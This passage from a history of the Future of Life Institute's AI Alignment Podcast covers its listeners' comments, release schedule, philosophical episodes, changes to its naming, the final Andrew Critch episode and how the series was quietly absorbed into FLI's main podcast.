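Researchers' comments under the transcripts are the best evidence that they took the series seriously. In the 2020 overview, Shlegeris said he didn't see how impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world too much, would scale to very powerful systems. When the overview was posted on a forum for alignment researchers, a researcher working on impact measures agreed with him, but said the point of the work was to become less confused about how AI systems come to seek power.

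Shah used the comments to correct his claim in the interview that, under one definition of power, an agent with extremely good beliefs never gains or loses any. He wrote that he had either confused two notions of power or not made clear which one he meant, and that the odd result applied to one definition of impact. This led to a long argument about how to measure impact. One researcher gave the example of a crowded bus where one passenger steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. You find the thief's impact on you by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the thief had done nothing. Shah answered that if you apply this test to other drivers, and "nothing" means falling unconscious at the wheel, then every driver who stays awake has a huge impact on you.

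Less experienced readers also commented. On another forum, someone thanked FLI for the Hubinger episode, explained their understanding of inner alignment, and asked for corrections. Hubinger replied that they had described deceptive alignment well, but that inner alignment covers other failures too. These people were keen enough to comment, so they tell us little about the typical listener.

CHAI publicised the series when its own people appeared on it, but was careless about the name. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018) mistakenly credited the show to the Future of Humanity Institute. CHAI's *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances* (2020) listed three episodes of the series as part of the "Future of Life Podcast", an understandable confusion because the two podcasts shared a feed.

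*FLI January, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020) listed an Irish Times item, *Anxious about AI?*, among FLI's press mentions. The item recommended FLI's "fascinating podcast with great interviewees" to people who enjoy "geeking out" about AI. It picked out the conversation between Harari and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, an episode of the main podcast. It did not mention Perry or the AI Alignment Podcast, so it isn't a review of this series.

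### Was the philosophy a distraction?

Two of the three most popular episodes by the end of 2019 were about moral realism and consciousness. Someone who had subscribed to learn about reward modelling might reasonably have felt that the series was drifting off topic. The January 2020 episode on identity is the clearest case. Kumar introduced it with Derek Parfit's thought experiment about a machine that scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars, and asked whether you have travelled or died, a question engineers didn't need to answer before training a model.

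Perry promised in the first episode to cover ethics, philosophy and psychology. From 2019 on, though, the series had more than twice as many technical episodes as episodes on moral philosophy and the mind combined.

Shah's first interview also shows how a technical question can turn into a philosophical one. He said he wouldn't want an AI system to work out people's values today and then pursue them forever. If people could one day upload themselves as software and make copies, a machine that had learned our present belief in equal votes might let one person make millions of copies and win every election. When Perry replied with a list of related problems, including personal identity over time and population ethics, Shah called it "a great description of why I am nervous around inverse reinforcement learning".

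Shah concluded from this that engineers should look for methods that don't depend on settling these questions. He preferred systems that do what people want now and change as people change. In the 2019 overview he separated the problem of aligning one system with one person from the much larger problem of making a future with AI go well. An hour on qualia probably does little for the narrow problem. But Perry had always meant the larger one, which he described to Shah as "just the question of civilization", and it is harder to say what is irrelevant to that. Even so, "in so far as they can inform the AI alignment problem" is a loose condition, and the episodes on consciousness and identity met it less obviously than Railton's or Gabriel's.

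The listening figures can't show whether philosophy drew people away from the technical episodes. The ranking would look the same whether any listeners Singer brought in stayed for Shah or never came back. To find out, FLI would have had to track individual listeners across episodes or ask them. Perry included a three-minute survey on how to improve the podcast with both parts of the 2019 overview, but FLI doesn't seem to have published the answers.

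## How often did it appear, and how did it end?

In FLI's June 2018 newsletter, Kumar promised a monthly alignment episode on the 15th "or the first Monday after", presumably for when the 15th fell on a weekend. Conn's podcast would follow on the last business day of the month, so subscribers to the shared feed could expect a new episode about every two weeks.

Perry had already skipped May by then. The table's dates for 2019 and 2020 come from the Future of Life Institute's list of his posts. Most of the 2018 dates come from the institute's podcast site, which is newer.

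| Year | Episodes | Months without one | Months with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (from April) | 7 | May, November | None |
| 2019 | 13 | June | January, April |
| 2020 (to September) | 9 | May | September |

Perry released 29 episodes over 30 calendar months, which matches FLI's own count of 29. He averaged about one a month but was less reliable about the day. Of the 27 episodes that followed Kumar's announcement, 15 came out on the promised day or the day after. Those 15 include none of the eight episodes from January to July 2019 but all six from November 2019 to April 2020, when Perry was also making a second podcast. The longest gap between episodes was 61 days, from Singer's in October 2018 to Shah's in December.

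Two of the clusters are easy to explain. The January 2019 interviews, with Hadfield-Menell and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, both have FLI's Puerto Rico conference in their titles, though according to PodM8, El Mhamdi's didn't reach the feed until 7 February. In April, FLI released Shah's long overview in two parts, two weeks apart. FLI doesn't seem to have explained any of the gaps, but in May 2020 Perry was clearly busy with the main podcast. He released an interview with the geneticist George Church there on 15 May, when an alignment episode was due.

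Counting the episodes on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website may give a different total. The first page of FLI's list for the series has 20 episodes, going back to 30 January 2019, but it omits Jade Leung's interview of 22 July 2019, even though FLI published it with "AI Alignment Podcast" in the title. The episode filter on FLI's podcast page also gives 29 for the series. If the filter counts the same incomplete list, an older page must include some other item that makes up the number.

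### Perry takes on a second podcast

In the autumn of 2019, Conn was making *Not Cool*, a series about climate change. Kumar wrote that Conn interviewed more than 30 experts for it. The series ran to 27 episodes between September and November, about two a week, which must have left her little time for other work. On 31 October, Perry released what appears to be his first episode as host of the main podcast, with the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a colleague at FLI.

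Perry kept the job after *Not Cool* finished. He probably took over because of Conn's climate work, but FLI doesn't appear to have given a reason.

At first Perry kept to both schedules. His alignment episodes came out in the middle of the month, and several of his main episodes came out on the last business day, as Conn's had (31 October, 31 December, 31 January and 28 February). From November 2019 to September 2020 he released eleven episodes of each podcast, about twice as many interviews a month as before.

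The two podcasts also became harder to tell apart by subject. The Future of Life Institute's list of Perry's 2020 posts includes a main podcast episode with Aguirre on "Identity, Information & the Nature of Reality" on 31 January, two weeks after the alignment series covered personal identity with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson. In February, the alignment series had an episode on current AI policy. Ten days later, Cullen O'Keefe discussed the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing the profits from very advanced AI, on the main podcast. His episode would have fitted the alignment series at least as well as the one with Pearce did.

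### The name disappears from the titles

The April 2020 overview with Shah and Shlegeris was the last episode with the series name in its title. This may not mean the series was ending, because FLI dropped the main podcast's name from titles at almost the same time. The Church interview in May was the last episode titled "FLI Podcast", and from 1 June, when Perry interviewed the author Sam Harris, neither podcast's name appeared in a title.

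FLI also moved the guest's name to the front of the title. In March it published "On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre", and in August "Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems". Putting the guest first makes sense if people choose episodes by who is on them. FLI had never applied the old labels consistently. In PodM8's copy of the feed, "AIAP" is missing from two earlier episodes, El Mhamdi's and an August 2018 conversation between Pearce and Brian Tomasik.

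Perry continued to use the name on air. He opened the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential* (2020), released on 15 June, with "Welcome to the AI Alignment Podcast". He then said that "our last episode" had been with Sam Harris, though that was the previous episode in the feed, not in the series. He also reminded listeners, for the last time, about an annual survey on "this podcast", and said that anyone who had been tuning in recently could skip the announcement. By then he seems to have thought of his listeners as one audience.

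Perry welcomed listeners to the AI Alignment Podcast again two weeks later, in the Hubinger interview. The descriptions of the last three episodes in the Future of Life Institute's audio feed, with Railton, Gabriel and Critch, also include the series name.

### The last episode

Andrew Critch's interview came out on 16 September 2020. He worked at CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Shah had studied, and had written a long paper with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. According to the Future of Life Institute's show notes, Critch thought existential risk was most likely to come from externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction.

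A company that sells an AI system has a commercial reason to make it do what the customer wants, but much less reason to prevent harm that arises when many systems, working for different people and companies, compete. Critch therefore asked which alignment problems industry would solve anyway and which it would leave unsolved. He also distinguished cases by the number of people and AI systems involved, from "single-single" (one person and one system) to "multi-multi".

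Critch's argument fit Perry's original idea of the series. In February 2018, Perry had said that technical success wouldn't be enough if developers were racing each other, and Critch gave a more precise reason to worry about this. FLI didn't present the episode as a finale, and the series had not been winding down. The last four interviews Perry released before the end of September, starting with Hubinger's on 1 July, were all for the alignment series, and Critch's came 13 days after Gabriel's.

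### Did FLI merge the two podcasts?

FLI did not mention the podcast ending in September 2020. *FLI September, 2020 Newsletter* (Yelizarova, 2020) described both of that month's interviews as episodes of the AI Alignment Podcast and linked to the two podcasts separately. The newsletter is dated 5 September, but it must be from the end of the month or later, since it includes an interview from the 30th.

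The next alignment episode was due on 15 October. That day, Perry instead released *Stephen Batchelor on Awakening, Embracing Existential Risk, and Secular Buddhism* (2020), which he opened with "Welcome to the Future of Life Institute Podcast". He called it a special episode and didn't say what had happened to the alignment series. The page still linked to "all the AI Alignment Podcasts".

Perry released six episodes between 30 September and 11 December, still about two a month. None of their descriptions mentions the AI Alignment Podcast. The episode that best fit the series was the 17 November interview with Mohamed Abdalla, a doctoral student who compared the way big technology companies influence universities with the tobacco industry's methods. Perry and Abdalla spent about five minutes on the race to build powerful AI. A year earlier, Perry had put a conversation about machine ethics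 and AI governance in the alignment series, but FLI's description of the Abdalla episode names no series.

Perry still spoke of two podcasts in January 2021, when he chose hosting "the FLI Podcast and AI Alignment Podcast" as his favourite project of 2020 in the Future of Life Institute's review of that year. He then discussed "the podcast" in the singular. He was looking back, so his choice doesn't show that he planned more alignment episodes.

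His other remarks that day suggest why he might have lost interest in a separate series. He said he had come to see that the public and governments "do not understand, in pretty simple ways" the risks of human extinction and global catastrophe, which he thought was easy to miss when surrounded by people who share those concerns. He wanted outreach to the public and to people in government who could shape laws and institutions. He was pleased that the podcast had interviewed experts in depth, but also that famous guests had brought in a wider range of listeners. He also praised a YouTube video about existential risk, narrated by Stephen Fry, which had about a million views. A label that meant little to anyone outside the field would have been less useful to a host with these priorities, though he didn't draw that conclusion himself.

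FLI's other staff had started using a single name. In *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2021), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, praised "our FLI podcast" and listed its guests, including Pinker, Russell and researchers from DeepMind and MIRI, all of whom Perry had interviewed for the alignment series. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI February 2021 Newsletter*, mentioned only the "Future of Life Podcast". Neither newsletter mentions a merger. FLI could have announced one between October and December 2020, since no newsletters from those months seem to be available, but nothing it published later refers to an announcement.

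Another clue comes from February 2021, when Perry released a conversation with the psychologist John Prendergast about non-dual awareness, a state in which the sense of being a separate self falls away. The description, in My Podcast Data's copy of the feed, calls it "not an FLI Podcast" but a special release on a subject Perry considered important to AI alignment and existential risk. He separated the episode from the main podcast and connected it with alignment, but he didn't use the AI Alignment Podcast name.

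The main podcast most likely absorbed the series without an announcement. Perry hosted both, for one audience, in one feed. Perhaps no one decided to end the series, and Perry may have meant to make another alignment episode but gradually stopped distinguishing the two shows. Either way, FLI's dates of 2018 to 2020 are right for the named series, which in practice ended with the Critch episode.

### Alignment interviews after the series

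Perry's interview with Roman Yampolskiy on 20 March 2021 could have belonged to the old series. Yampolskiy had been one of its first guests, in July 2018, when he and Perry discussed simulated worlds. In the 2021 interview, he argued that there are limits to how far people can explain, understand or control advanced AI. They also discussed virtual worlds again, this time as a possible solution to "multi-multi alignment", the term Critch had used six months before.

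In May, Perry spoke to Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The topics in the episode's timestamps include whether moral questions have true or false answers, which Perry had been asking guests since 2018. They also include how to solve the parts of alignment that commercial incentives won't, which had been Critch's subject. FLI's descriptions of the Yampolskiy and Selman episodes don't name either podcast. Shah returned on 2 November to discuss the state of AGI safety research, his fourth interview of this kind with Perry.

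Perry's interviews about autonomous weapons show the same change. His March 2020 interview with Paul Scharre was part of the AI Alignment Podcast, but his February 2021 interview with Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn, an expert on drone swarms, was released without that name.

FLI released far fewer alignment interviews after the series ended, though. Perry had made nine episodes of the series in the first nine months of 2020. In all of 2021, only the interviews with Yampolskiy, Selman and Shah were mainly about the safety or alignment of advanced AI, though others touched on it. Other episodes covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the possibility of alien technology. FLI also released fewer episodes overall. Its lists and feed have 22 for 2020, counting both podcasts, and 14 for 2021. The lists may be incomplete, but the drop in alignment interviews is clear.

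### Perry's successor and the archive

Perry's last episodes were probably the two that the Future of Life Institute released early in 2022, though its podcast archive doesn't name the hosts. The philosopher David Chalmers talks about virtual worlds in the first, dated 26 January, and two of the institute's staff members discuss a worldbuilding contest in the second, dated 9 February. The archive lists no more episodes until 6 October, when a run of episodes on nuclear war begins.

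Gus Docker now hosts and directs the podcast. He studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Gus Docker*. The institute doesn't say when he started, but he most likely took over around the eight-month break in 2022. Alignment is still one of the podcast's subjects. In June 2026, the institute's podcast site included an episode with Ryan Kidd, who helps train AI safety researchers, on whether AI could do alignment research for us.

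The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now calls the AI Alignment Podcast a "sequence". In January 2026, FLI's podcast page listed it under "Limited-series podcasts on pressing issues", along with *Not Cool* and *Imagine A World*, an eight-episode series from 2023. The term "limited series" suits the other two better, since each lasted no more than three months. Perry's series ran for nearly two and a half years, and FLI gave no end date when it launched the podcast in 2018. The same page still had several listener reviews praising Perry as the host.

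The newer podcast site is a poor guide to the series, since only 18 of the 29 episodes had the series tag in August 2026. The eleven untagged episodes included the interviews with Hubinger, Railton, Gabriel and Peter Singer, the last of which Perry had called the most popular of all. The list on FLI's main website is a better place to start for the whole series, though Leung's episode has to be looked up separately.
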